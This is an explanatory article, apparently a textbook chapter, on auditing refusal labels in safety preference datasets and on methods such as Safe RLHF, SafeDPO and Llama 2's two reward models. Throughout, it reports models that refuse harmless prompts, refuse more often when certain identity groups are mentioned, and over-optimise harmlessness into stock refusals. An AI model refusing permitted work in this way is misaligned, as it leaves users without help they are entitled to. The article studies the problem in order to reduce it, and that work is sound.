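Labelling instructions describe what a team wanted its preference pairs to reward, but training follows the labels people actually gave. The two can differ widely, especially when a team reuses a public dataset collected for another purpose. A team can measure the difference before training by reading responses, fitting simple models to the labels, or both.

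### Measurable and expressed preferences

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) separates two properties of a dataset. Its *measurable preferences* are the ways the two responses to a prompt consistently differ. Its *expressed preferences* are the differences that predict which response won. For example, a pair of responses in which one is a refusal and the other a robbery plan can be used to measure whether people favour refusing, and its label records which response they preferred.

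How a team generates responses largely determines what it can measure. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the responses came from 21 different models and often differed in whether the model engaged with the question. Annotators for another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction, but a single model wrote four answers expressing diverse values. Those answers differed in content, such as luxury versus budget travel, but hardly at all in whether they refused. A team can check how much its responses differ in refusal before paying for any labels.

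Movva and colleagues find such differences without listing them in advance. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds this difference from 32 features, with only about four active for any given pair. This restriction pushes each feature towards representing one recognisable contrast. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when response B does.

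To name each feature, the researchers give a language model five pairs in which the feature is strong and have it describe the contrast, for example as "refuses user's request". Another model then marks which response fits the description better in each of 300 other pairs. If its marks don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers discard the description.

Up to this point the method ignores the labels. The last step relates each feature to them with a logistic regression:

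$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(a + b\,z + c\,\ell).$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted numbers. The model includes the length term because people often favour longer responses, and without it a dislike of short answers could look like a dislike of refusals. The researchers use the fitted model to compute a change in win rate, which is the chance that a response wins when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus the chance when it has less. A change of −30 points means that, at equal length, the response with more of the feature wins roughly 35% of the time and its rival 65%. The researchers also shuffle the order of the responses.

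### Opposite preferences in public datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table shows a prominent refusal feature from each of four of them. HH-RLHF is the public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons from 2022. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, and the Tulu 3 mixture is the preference data for a family of open models. LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models.

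| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 | 15% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |

The LMArena feature is refusal and the other three are compliance, so their signs have opposite meanings. HH-RLHF's labellers tended to favour refusal, while LMArena's voters tended to favour compliance, so a team that mixes the two datasets gives its reward model contradictory examples.

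The preference in HH-RLHF is also weak. By the arithmetic above, a response that engages with a violent or illegal request still wins about 43% of the time. Some of that weakness may come from the method. The features achieved 93% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The list of features therefore omits much of what predicts the HH-RLHF labels. The estimates are also correlations, and the regression controls only for length.

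Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. They found that models had correctly declined toxic or sexual requests and that voters overwhelmingly chose the other response. But the autoencoder is given only the responses, so its figure of −31 points combines these cases with any refusals of harmless requests, which voters have good reason to dislike. Anyone using the method to study refusals should run it separately on harmful and harmless prompts.

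Written feedback can have the same problem as votes. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the praise and complaints that users write during ordinary conversations, which some developers use as a free training signal. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise models for not refusing improper requests. However, refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before praise as before complaints. A team that trains on such feedback should worry more about users praising answers to improper requests than about how often they complain of refusals.

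Movva and colleagues also tried to repair the dataset. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and the loser, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result. Accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models where guessing scores 25%. The "+37%" in their abstract is this increase in percentage points. Scores on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change detectably.

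The experiment shows that a small number of labels can teach a reward model to prefer unsafe answers, since 8.9% accuracy is far worse than guessing. Even after the repair, the reward model got more than half of the safety cases wrong. The researchers did not train a policy with the repaired reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how a deployed assistant would behave.

### Reading the preferred responses

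Statistics comparing preferred and rejected responses may not show how bad the preferred ones are. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, about a tenth of the total, looking only at the version crowdworkers had preferred. They called a conversation acceptable if the model refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful and offered advice. Only 11.8% met that standard. In 44.5% the model had failed to perform, for example by repeating the question, misunderstanding it or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and had been preferred only because the alternative was worse. Only one researcher judged each conversation, so the exact shares depend on individual judgement, but the acceptable share would remain small under any plausible correction.

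In the dataset's defence, preference labels are relative. A crowdworker who prefers vague advice about robbing a bank to a detailed plan has not endorsed the advice. Preference training uses only the comparison, so a pair of bad responses can still push the model in the right direction. Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers made only relative judgements. Based on the −14 points in the table above, the overall direction does seem to be towards refusing.

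The reply doesn't help with supervised fine-tuning, however. Many developers, including Rafailov and colleagues in the original DPO experiments, first fine-tune the model on the preferred responses. At that stage the model imitates the harmful winners along with the good ones. The reply is also weak when the winner is a failed response, such as garbled text that beats a harmful answer. The label then rewards garbled text, and the model can lower its loss by becoming less competent. Bai and colleagues noted of their own data that a choice between two bad responses teaches a model only what to avoid.

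Absolute labels avoid much of this. PKU-SafeRLHF marks each response as safe or unsafe, and *Suan* (2026) uses those marks to construct its DPO pairs. The dataset also covers 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, which *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses to train a safety reward model. The safety marks let a team distinguish pairs in which a safe response was preferred to an unsafe one from pairs in which both responses were unsafe and the less harmful one was preferred.

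Chehbouni and colleagues then tested what models learn from HH-RLHF. They took three older models without extensive safety training, fine-tuned each on the preferred responses and then applied DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. They trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness data, another on the full dataset, and a third on the full dataset minus the prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They evaluated the models on XSTest, a benchmark of unsafe prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them.

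| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Without identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Without identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
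| | Without identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harmlessness data taught the models to refuse, but some of the apparent refusals were signs of confusion. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also occur when a model apologises for not understanding. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's responses after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. This high rate fits the large share of failures among the preferred responses.

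Refusal rates also varied by the group mentioned. Chehbouni and colleagues substituted each identity term in turn into XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". In the training data, "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming half, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness half. A model could therefore learn to associate certain groups with requests it should refuse.

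Removing prompts with identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost all the groups tested. This supports the explanation, but removing them also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts for all three models, so part of the drop may reflect weaker refusal training in general. The crude detector is a less serious problem for the comparison between groups, because the prompts differed only in the identity term and a confused apology is no more useful to the user than a refusal.

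### When annotators disagree about refusals

A single label also doesn't show whether other people would have chosen the same response. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair. When slight preferences were excluded, annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers then read a sample of the disagreements to find the causes. In the MultiPref sample, 5% of the disagreements involved a refusal and an answer, while 20% involved two different refusals, which suggests that people often disagree about how a model should refuse.

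Teams usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which teaches the reward model that one response is clearly better. In HelpSteer2, annotators score helpfulness from 1 to 5. A reward model trained on the combined scores put the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and still 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. Zhang and colleagues got somewhat better results from reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response. These models could identify disputed pairs better than chance, but far from reliably.

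Language models used as judges have their own preferences. Zhang and colleagues gave one a general-purpose judging prompt and pairs of responses, based on Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, on which people disagreed. When one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both refused, it chose the one with judgemental language 65% of the time and the other 25%, and it tended to reject plain statements that the model can't help. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, by contrast, rank a judgemental refusal below a polite one. A judge model without a written policy in its instructions could therefore fill a dataset with labels that reward judgemental refusals.

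Annotators can disagree for reasons that need different fixes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misunderstanding the task, working from an unclear policy, and holding different values. The researchers studied 350 conversations between people and chatbots, each rated by 123 annotators. For each annotator, they fitted a short set of rules, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject", and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels.

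Some annotators marked safe replies as unsafe because the *user's* message was harmful, although the task was to judge the model's reply. In preference data, that mistake would erase the difference between a refusal and harmful help, but clearer instructions could fix it. Other annotators objected when a model changed the subject without openly refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't cover such replies, so the team would need to decide whether they were good enough. Where groups of annotators hold different values, clearer wording won't produce agreement, and a majority vote removes the minority's view from the data.

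Disputed cases can still be worth labelling. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected new labels for borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Annotators agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing the original labels with the new ones still slightly raised a trained classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.800 to 0.811.

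A labeller may even judge the same prompt inconsistently. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) used a language model to answer set questions about each prompt and response, such as whether the user asked for actionable steps and whether the model refused. Eight fixed rules then turned the answers into a verdict on each response, and the response with the better verdict was labelled as preferred. Because the answers are stored, anyone can recompute a label and see which answers produced it.

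In an earlier version, the labelling model described the prompt separately for each response, and its two descriptions differed for 291 of 481 pairs. When Lyu and Rahmani used one description for both responses, 65 of the 465 usable labels reversed. They then trained a 12-billion-parameter model with DPO five times on each set of labels. The trained model refused 40.8% of harmless look-alikes with the new labels and 43.8% with the old ones, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. The experiment is small and exploratory, but it suggests that inconsistent descriptions of prompts can affect over-refusal. Stored descriptions can still be wrong. Compared with human annotators, the labelling model wrongly reported a request for actionable steps in 43 of 182 prompts.

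### Whether the labels record preferences at all

Most of this work assumes that annotators have preferences and that the difficulty is in interpreting or combining them. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in human ratings of AI conversations and prompts.

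In PRISM, one annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the PluriHarms dataset, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

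The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If a team uses such verdicts to decide when a refusal should be the preferred response, the choice of annotators could reverse many of its labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain them. Their evidence is narrower than their claim, though. It comes from numerical ratings, and choosing between two concrete responses may be easier than putting a number on harm. They tested the effect of wording on only seven pairs of prompts. The scale might also produce part of the lean, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room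 to be inconsistent. They say it is an open question whether removing inconsistent annotators leads to better reward models. A team can use their diagnostic without accepting the whole argument, by hiding some repeated and reworded items among the labelling tasks and checking whether the answers change.

### Recovering a rubric from a reward model

After training a reward model, a team can examine what it learned from the labels. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from OpenAI that searches for a written rubric that reproduces a reward model's choices. A language model drafts rubrics, and a separate judge model uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses. A rubric scores well if the judge's preference probabilities have a small KL divergence from the reward model's. Reinforcement learning trains the drafting model to produce high-scoring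 rubrics, and the model receives earlier attempts as input when it writes new ones.

Sodhi and colleagues applied the method to two reward models, one trained on preferences from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on preferences from people who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for ordinary users favours concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies" occur, and the published part has no category for safety. According to that rubric, the reward model may also penalise "over-caution or refusal to guess". The experts' rubric has a category for refusing unsafe requests, and favours refusals of fewer than 60 words without excessive apology.

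These rubrics are useful as leads for further checks. The remark about over-caution concerns users who invite speculation, so it isn't evidence that ordinary users dislike refusals of harmful requests. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, which may explain part of the contrast. For ordinary users, the rubrics were about 76% accurate, so they left much of the reward model's behaviour unexplained. Sodhi and colleagues haven't established whether training on an edited rubric would change a policy's behaviour as intended.

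### An audit to run before training

Any audit needs a way to recognise refusals, and automatic tools make mistakes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two tools, a trained safety classifier called WildGuard and a search for stock phrases, with human judgements on responses to XSTest. WildGuard agreed with the human majority 89.5% of the time, and with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. The phrase search did worse. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), people checked 500 responses that a small judge model had labelled as refusals and found that 27% contained a substantive answer, often surrounded by lengthy hedging.

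With the refusals identified, the most informative check is a simple count. The figures below are invented.

| Prompts | All pairs | Pairs with exactly one refusal | Refusal preferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Should be refused | 6,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 (80%) |
| Should be answered | 4,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,700 | 1,320 (78%) |

The total looks reasonable for a safety dataset, but refusals also win most of the comparisons on harmless prompts, which encourages over-refusal. Only 200 pairs are relevant to that problem. Among the harmful prompts, three quarters of the pairs contain either two refusals or none, so they are not counted.

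A team could carry out the whole audit in this order:

1. Sort the prompts by their text alone, using the written policy, into those the model should refuse, answer or answer in part. Handle by hand any prompt that an automatic labeller fails to process. In a test by Lyu and Rahmani, the labelling model failed on 8 of 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, and on none of the other 178 prompts.
2. Tag each response as a refusal, an answer, a partial answer or a failure to perform, and check a sample of every tag by hand.
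3. Make the count shown above. Repeat it for pairs of similar length, and for prompts that mention particular groups of people.
4. Read 400 randomly chosen winners from the harmful prompts and sort them as Chehbouni and colleagues did. A sample of that size gives each share to within about five percentage points. Keep harmful and failed winners out of any supervised fine-tuning.
5. Look for differences that nobody thought to list, with a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool, separately for harmful and harmless prompts.
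6. Have annotators label a few hundred pairs again without telling them, with the order of the responses reversed in some. Ask about the disputed pairs, to learn whether the annotators misread the task, found the policy unclear or disagreed with it.
7. Train a small reward model and test it on pairs it hasn't seen. Include harmless look-alikes, and sets of prompts that differ only in an identity term.
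8. Where a good refusal lost to harmful help, swap the labels. Where both responses are bad, write a better one or drop the pair. Then repeat the count and the reward model test.

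## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness data in one training stage

Developers usually mix safety pairs with a larger number of ordinary helpfulness pairs and train on both at once. Both kinds of data change the same weights, and training on either kind alone produces an unbalanced model. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with models trained by DPO. When asked for a Python snippet with a loop, a model trained only on safety data explained that Python has loops but wrote no code. A model trained only on helpfulness data wrote the code, but it also gave a harmful answer when asked whether cocaine or heroin feels better.

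Training on only one kind of data can also skew a reward model. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), a reward model trained only on red-teaming questions scored answers to ordinary instructions as harmful, but stopped doing so once helpfulness examples were added. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model to score responses to every prompt in the mix, so an error like this would teach the policy to avoid answering ordinary questions.

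### One reward model for both kinds of data

Bai and colleagues measured how much the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data matter. They trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with the total fixed at 42,000 comparisons, and tested each model on new comparisons of both kinds.

Reward models trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance (about 50%) on the other, so they had learned a preference that was usually wrong for it. On the robbery prompt, a reward model trained only for helpfulness would tend to score the plan higher because it is the more obliging response. One trained only on red-teaming data would tend to score an evasive answer higher than a useful one. Reward models trained on both kinds could do well on both.

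The exact proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data mattered less for larger reward models. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models are better at telling the two kinds apart.

They also tried changing the weight of each kind of data instead of the amount:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

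Raising $w$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The conflict seems fairly specific to these two goals. With comparisons of summaries mixed in, large reward models performed as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone.

A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs doesn't show how the trained policy will behave. A developer with a large reward model may be able to worry less about the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data when training it, but still has to check the policy.

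### Over-optimised harmlessness

Reinforcement learning has its own data mix, the prompts the policy responds to during training. This mix was probably wrong in the early runs where Bai and colleagues saw models recommend therapy at any sign of displeasure. The policy's harmlessness scores had already reached the top of the range in the comparison data, but its helpfulness scores were still well within that range. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

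Refusing is easier to learn than giving useful answers. The model only has to detect that a request is harmful, and the same stock reply then works whether the user wants help with a robbery, a scam or a poisoning. Useful answers to a tax question and a programming question have almost nothing in common. Because updates from many harmful prompts can reinforce the same few words of refusal, the model may start using them whenever a prompt looks slightly sensitive.

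Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by raising the share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which required no new labels. Collecting more red-teaming comparisons might not have helped, because if refusing is the least harmful response, a policy that refuses is already close to the best possible score. The comparisons they collected later were also mostly for helpfulness. Over the whole project, they gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons (27% of the total).

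### Llama 2's two reward models

A developer can also score helpfulness and safety separately. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of open models, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness, $R_h$, and another for safety, $R_s$. Each still needed some data of the other kind. Helpfulness comparisons made up 10% of the safety model's training data and were especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. The helpfulness model, whose training data included safety comparisons, correctly ranked 62.8% of Meta's safety test pairs, close to the safety model's 64.5%. The safety data seems to have prevented the below-chance scores that Bai and colleagues saw.

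During PPO, a rule chose which score to use:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15,\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. It then rescaled the selected reward score and subtracted a KL penalty, with $\beta$ set to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

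On a tagged prompt, the reward ignores helpfulness. If the prompt is actually harmless, a refusal and a good answer are scored only on safety, which could encourage over-refusal. On other prompts, safety affects the reward only if the response's safety score is below the 0.15 threshold. In Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it. If an unsafe response to an untagged prompt scored above the threshold, it would be rewarded for its helpfulness.

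The method needs two sets of comparisons, collected under separate guidelines. For the safety set, annotators recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% neither was. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

Meta also tested how much safety data the mix needed. The researchers made six mixtures, each combining about 900,000 helpfulness samples with between 0 and 100% of about 100,000 safety samples, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on each. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose substantially and the very unsafe responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. The researchers thought they had enough helpfulness data to prevent a drop.

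An average can hide a problem that affects few prompts. False refusals became more common as Meta added safety data. With all the safety data included, they still affected only about 0.05% of the helpfulness test prompts, but they were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts written to look harmful, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* reports a more extreme case, in which a model trained on a mix with only 2,000 safety instructions responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of a set of test questions. Neither the number of safety examples nor their share of the mix is enough to predict over-refusal, so it has to be measured on harmless prompts that look harmful.

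### A limit on harm

*Safe RLHF*, from Peking University, treats safety as a constraint while training the policy to be more helpful. Annotators first mark each response as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then rank the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separating the two made the labels more consistent, with annotators agreeing 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% for a single overall preference.

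The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harm labels train a *cost model*, $C$, which gives higher values to more harmful responses. For a pair in which $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big),$$

where $s_i$ is $+1$ if response $i$ is harmful and $-1$ if it is safe. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. The safety marks therefore give the cost a meaningful zero, which an ordinary reward model's scores lack. Without it, a limit on the cost would mean nothing.

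The policy should then maximise helpfulness subject to the limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

The setting $d$ makes the limit stricter as it grows. To solve the problem, the researchers turn it into

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big)\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, the price that the policy pays per unit of cost. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$. While the average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. When the average is under the limit, $\lambda$ falls, and training can concentrate on helpfulness. This directly addresses the over-optimisation that Bai and colleagues described, because the policy gains little from becoming even more cautious once it is safe enough.

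Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' own test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators found the final model much more helpful than the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Alpaca-7B was weak in both respects, so it had plenty of room to improve. New red-teaming prompts in the second and third rounds probably also contributed to the improvement.

A comparison with fixed weights is better evidence for the multiplier itself. The researchers trained policies on $R - \nu C$ with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Low and high values improved one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still fell short of *Safe RLHF* when GPT-4 judged the results. Using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost reduced harm much less than using the cost model did.

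### SafeDPO

*Safe RLHF* needs a reward model, a cost model and reinforcement learning. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, aim for a similar result with little more than DPO. They start from pairs ranked for helpfulness, in which each response also has a label $h$, equal to 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Before training, they edit the pairs:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
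- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both responses are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

The loss for each remaining pair is the DPO loss with one addition:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l) - (h_l - h_w)\Delta\big).$$

The margin $\Delta$ applies only when a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one, and it requires a larger gap between their implicit rewards. With a gap of 1.8, the loss is 0.15 without a margin and 0.80 with $\Delta = 2$, so training keeps widening the gap.

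Kim and colleagues prove that the best possible policy under this loss never gives an unsafe response, provided that the reference policy gives safe responses at least some minimum probability. The margin $\Delta$ doesn't change that optimum, where the gap between safe and unsafe responses is already infinite, but real training stops well before reaching it. Values of $\Delta$ from 0 to 20 gave similar safety, while a value of 50 made the model less helpful.

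The table shows results on XSTest, the benchmark of unsafe prompts and harmless look-alikes, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

| Training | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts answered harmlessly |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, with unsafe winners removed | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| *Safe RLHF* | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| *SafeDPO* | 12.4% | 100% |

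Removing the pairs in which an unsafe response was preferred helped only a little. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs is probably much more effective because many of the pairs compare a tempting harmful answer with a safe one, and the model most needs to learn from that comparison.

On XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, *SafeDPO* gave 31 fewer harmful responses than *Safe RLHF* but refused 23 more harmless prompts. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how dangerous the avoided responses were. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict constraint, which encourages caution with harmless prompts that share words with harmful ones.

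Human annotators rated *SafeDPO* and *Safe RLHF* almost equally on 100 questions from the training benchmark. *SafeDPO* scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, and *Safe RLHF* scored 0.932 and 0.497. The SFT model that both started from scored 0.43 and 0.868. GPT-4, however, had rated *SafeDPO* the most helpful of all the methods. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favours safer responses even when asked only about helpfulness, so automated comparisons may overstate how helpful cautious models are.

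The method needs a safety label for each response in addition to the helpfulness ranking. It also wastes some labels. In a dataset like Llama 2's, it would drop the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, which made up 35% of the safety pairs.

### Bi-factorial preference optimization

The method of Zhang and colleagues uses the same labels but keeps every pair. Let $y_1$ be the more helpful response and $y_2$ the less helpful one, and let $I(y)$ be 1 if a response is safe and 0 otherwise. Each pair gets a target value,

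$$g = \tfrac{3}{2} I(y_1) - \tfrac{1}{2} I(y_2) - \alpha,$$

and the loss is the squared distance from that target:

$$\Big(\log\rho_\theta(y_1) - \log\rho_\theta(y_2) - \frac{g}{\tau}\Big)^2.$$

Here $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used in the main experiment, there are four possible targets:

| Which responses are safe | Target $g$ | Response favoured |
|---|---:|---|
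| Only the more helpful one | 1 | More helpful |
| Both | 0.5 | More helpful |
| Neither | −0.5 | Less helpful |
| Only the less helpful one | −1 | Less helpful |

When both responses are harmful, the loss favours the less helpful one. Zhang and colleagues show that minimising this loss is equivalent to RLHF with a reward that multiplies a safety term by a helpfulness term.

In one experiment, researchers trained Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. The safety data included a safety label for each response. The researchers assumed that every response in the helpfulness data was safe because people had already filtered it. A developer who makes the same assumption about an unfiltered dataset would reward any harmful answers it contains.

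The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow ordinary instructions, and the share of responses that were harmless when the researchers tried to elicit harmful content.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Harmless responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.3 | 96.9% |
| DPO, both | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| IPO, both | 13.2 | 89.8% |
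| Bi-factorial method, both | 13.3 | 95.2% |

Plain DPO on the mixed data produced a less safe model than DPO on helpfulness data alone. Zhang and colleagues think training on a naive mix favoured the helpfulness data. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the helpfulness-only model is Zephyr, a published model whose training may have differed in other ways. Even so, adding safety pairs to a DPO dataset doesn't guarantee a safer model.

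IPO, or identity preference optimization, is a relative of DPO that also uses a squared loss but gives every pair the same target. On the same mix it reached 89.8%, which suggests that most of the improvement over DPO came from the form of the loss and only a smaller part from the new targets. Details of sampling mattered too. Taking equal numbers of helpfulness and safety examples in each batch gave 92.9% harmless responses, against 88.8% when the researchers drew at random from the combined data, although the main experiment used equal amounts of each. The AlpacaEval score fell from 15.6 to 12.8. (Both of these runs had $\alpha = 0$.)

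### Three responses under a score, a sum and a constraint

To see when each approach leads to a refusal, suppose as an invented example that the policy can answer the robbery prompt in three ways. The single score comes from one reward model trained on mixed data, $R$ measures helpfulness, and $C$ is the cost, which is positive for harmful responses.

| Response | Single score | $R$ | $C$ | $R - 0.5C$ | $R - 0.8C$ | $R - 2C$ |
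|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal with debt advice | **3.0** | 1 | −2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | **5.0** |
| General remarks about bank security | 2.1 | 2 | −1 | 2.5 | **2.8** | 4.0 |
| Robbery plan | 1.2 | 4 | 2 | **3.0** | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The reward model's single score is higher for the refusal because its training labels favoured refusing such prompts. If helpfulness pairs had dominated the mix, the plan might have scored higher. To change which response scores higher, the developer has to change the data or how it is weighted, then retrain the reward model.

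With a weighted sum, the choice depends on $\nu$. The plan scores highest when $\nu$ is below 0.67, the general remarks between 0.67 and 1, and the refusal above 1. But in a sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. At $\nu = 2$ the refusal scores highest of the three, but a more detailed plan with a helpfulness of 10 and the same cost as the original plan would score 6 and beat it.

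A limit of zero on the cost of *every* response excludes the plan, however helpful it is. The general remarks are then the best allowed response, since they are more helpful than the refusal. The refusal is best only if the limit is strict enough to exclude the general remarks too, for example with $d = 1.5$.

*Safe RLHF* limits the average cost, which is a weaker constraint than limiting the cost of each response. With $d = 0$, a policy could give the plan a third of the time and the general remarks otherwise. Its average cost would be zero and its average helpfulness would be 2.67, higher than if it always gave the general remarks. At $d = 1$ the best policy never gives the plan, and at $d = 2$ it always refuses. These figures ignore the KL penalty. In real training the average also covers many prompts, so many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones.

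Llama 2's rule would choose the refusal if the prompt was tagged as risky and the safety model scored the refusal highest. *SafeDPO* and the bi-factorial method would rank the general remarks first, the refusal second and the plan last. Both methods would rank the refusal first only if annotators marked the general remarks as unsafe. How often the trained model refuses therefore depends heavily on which responses the annotation guidelines classify as unsafe.

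### Training in sequence

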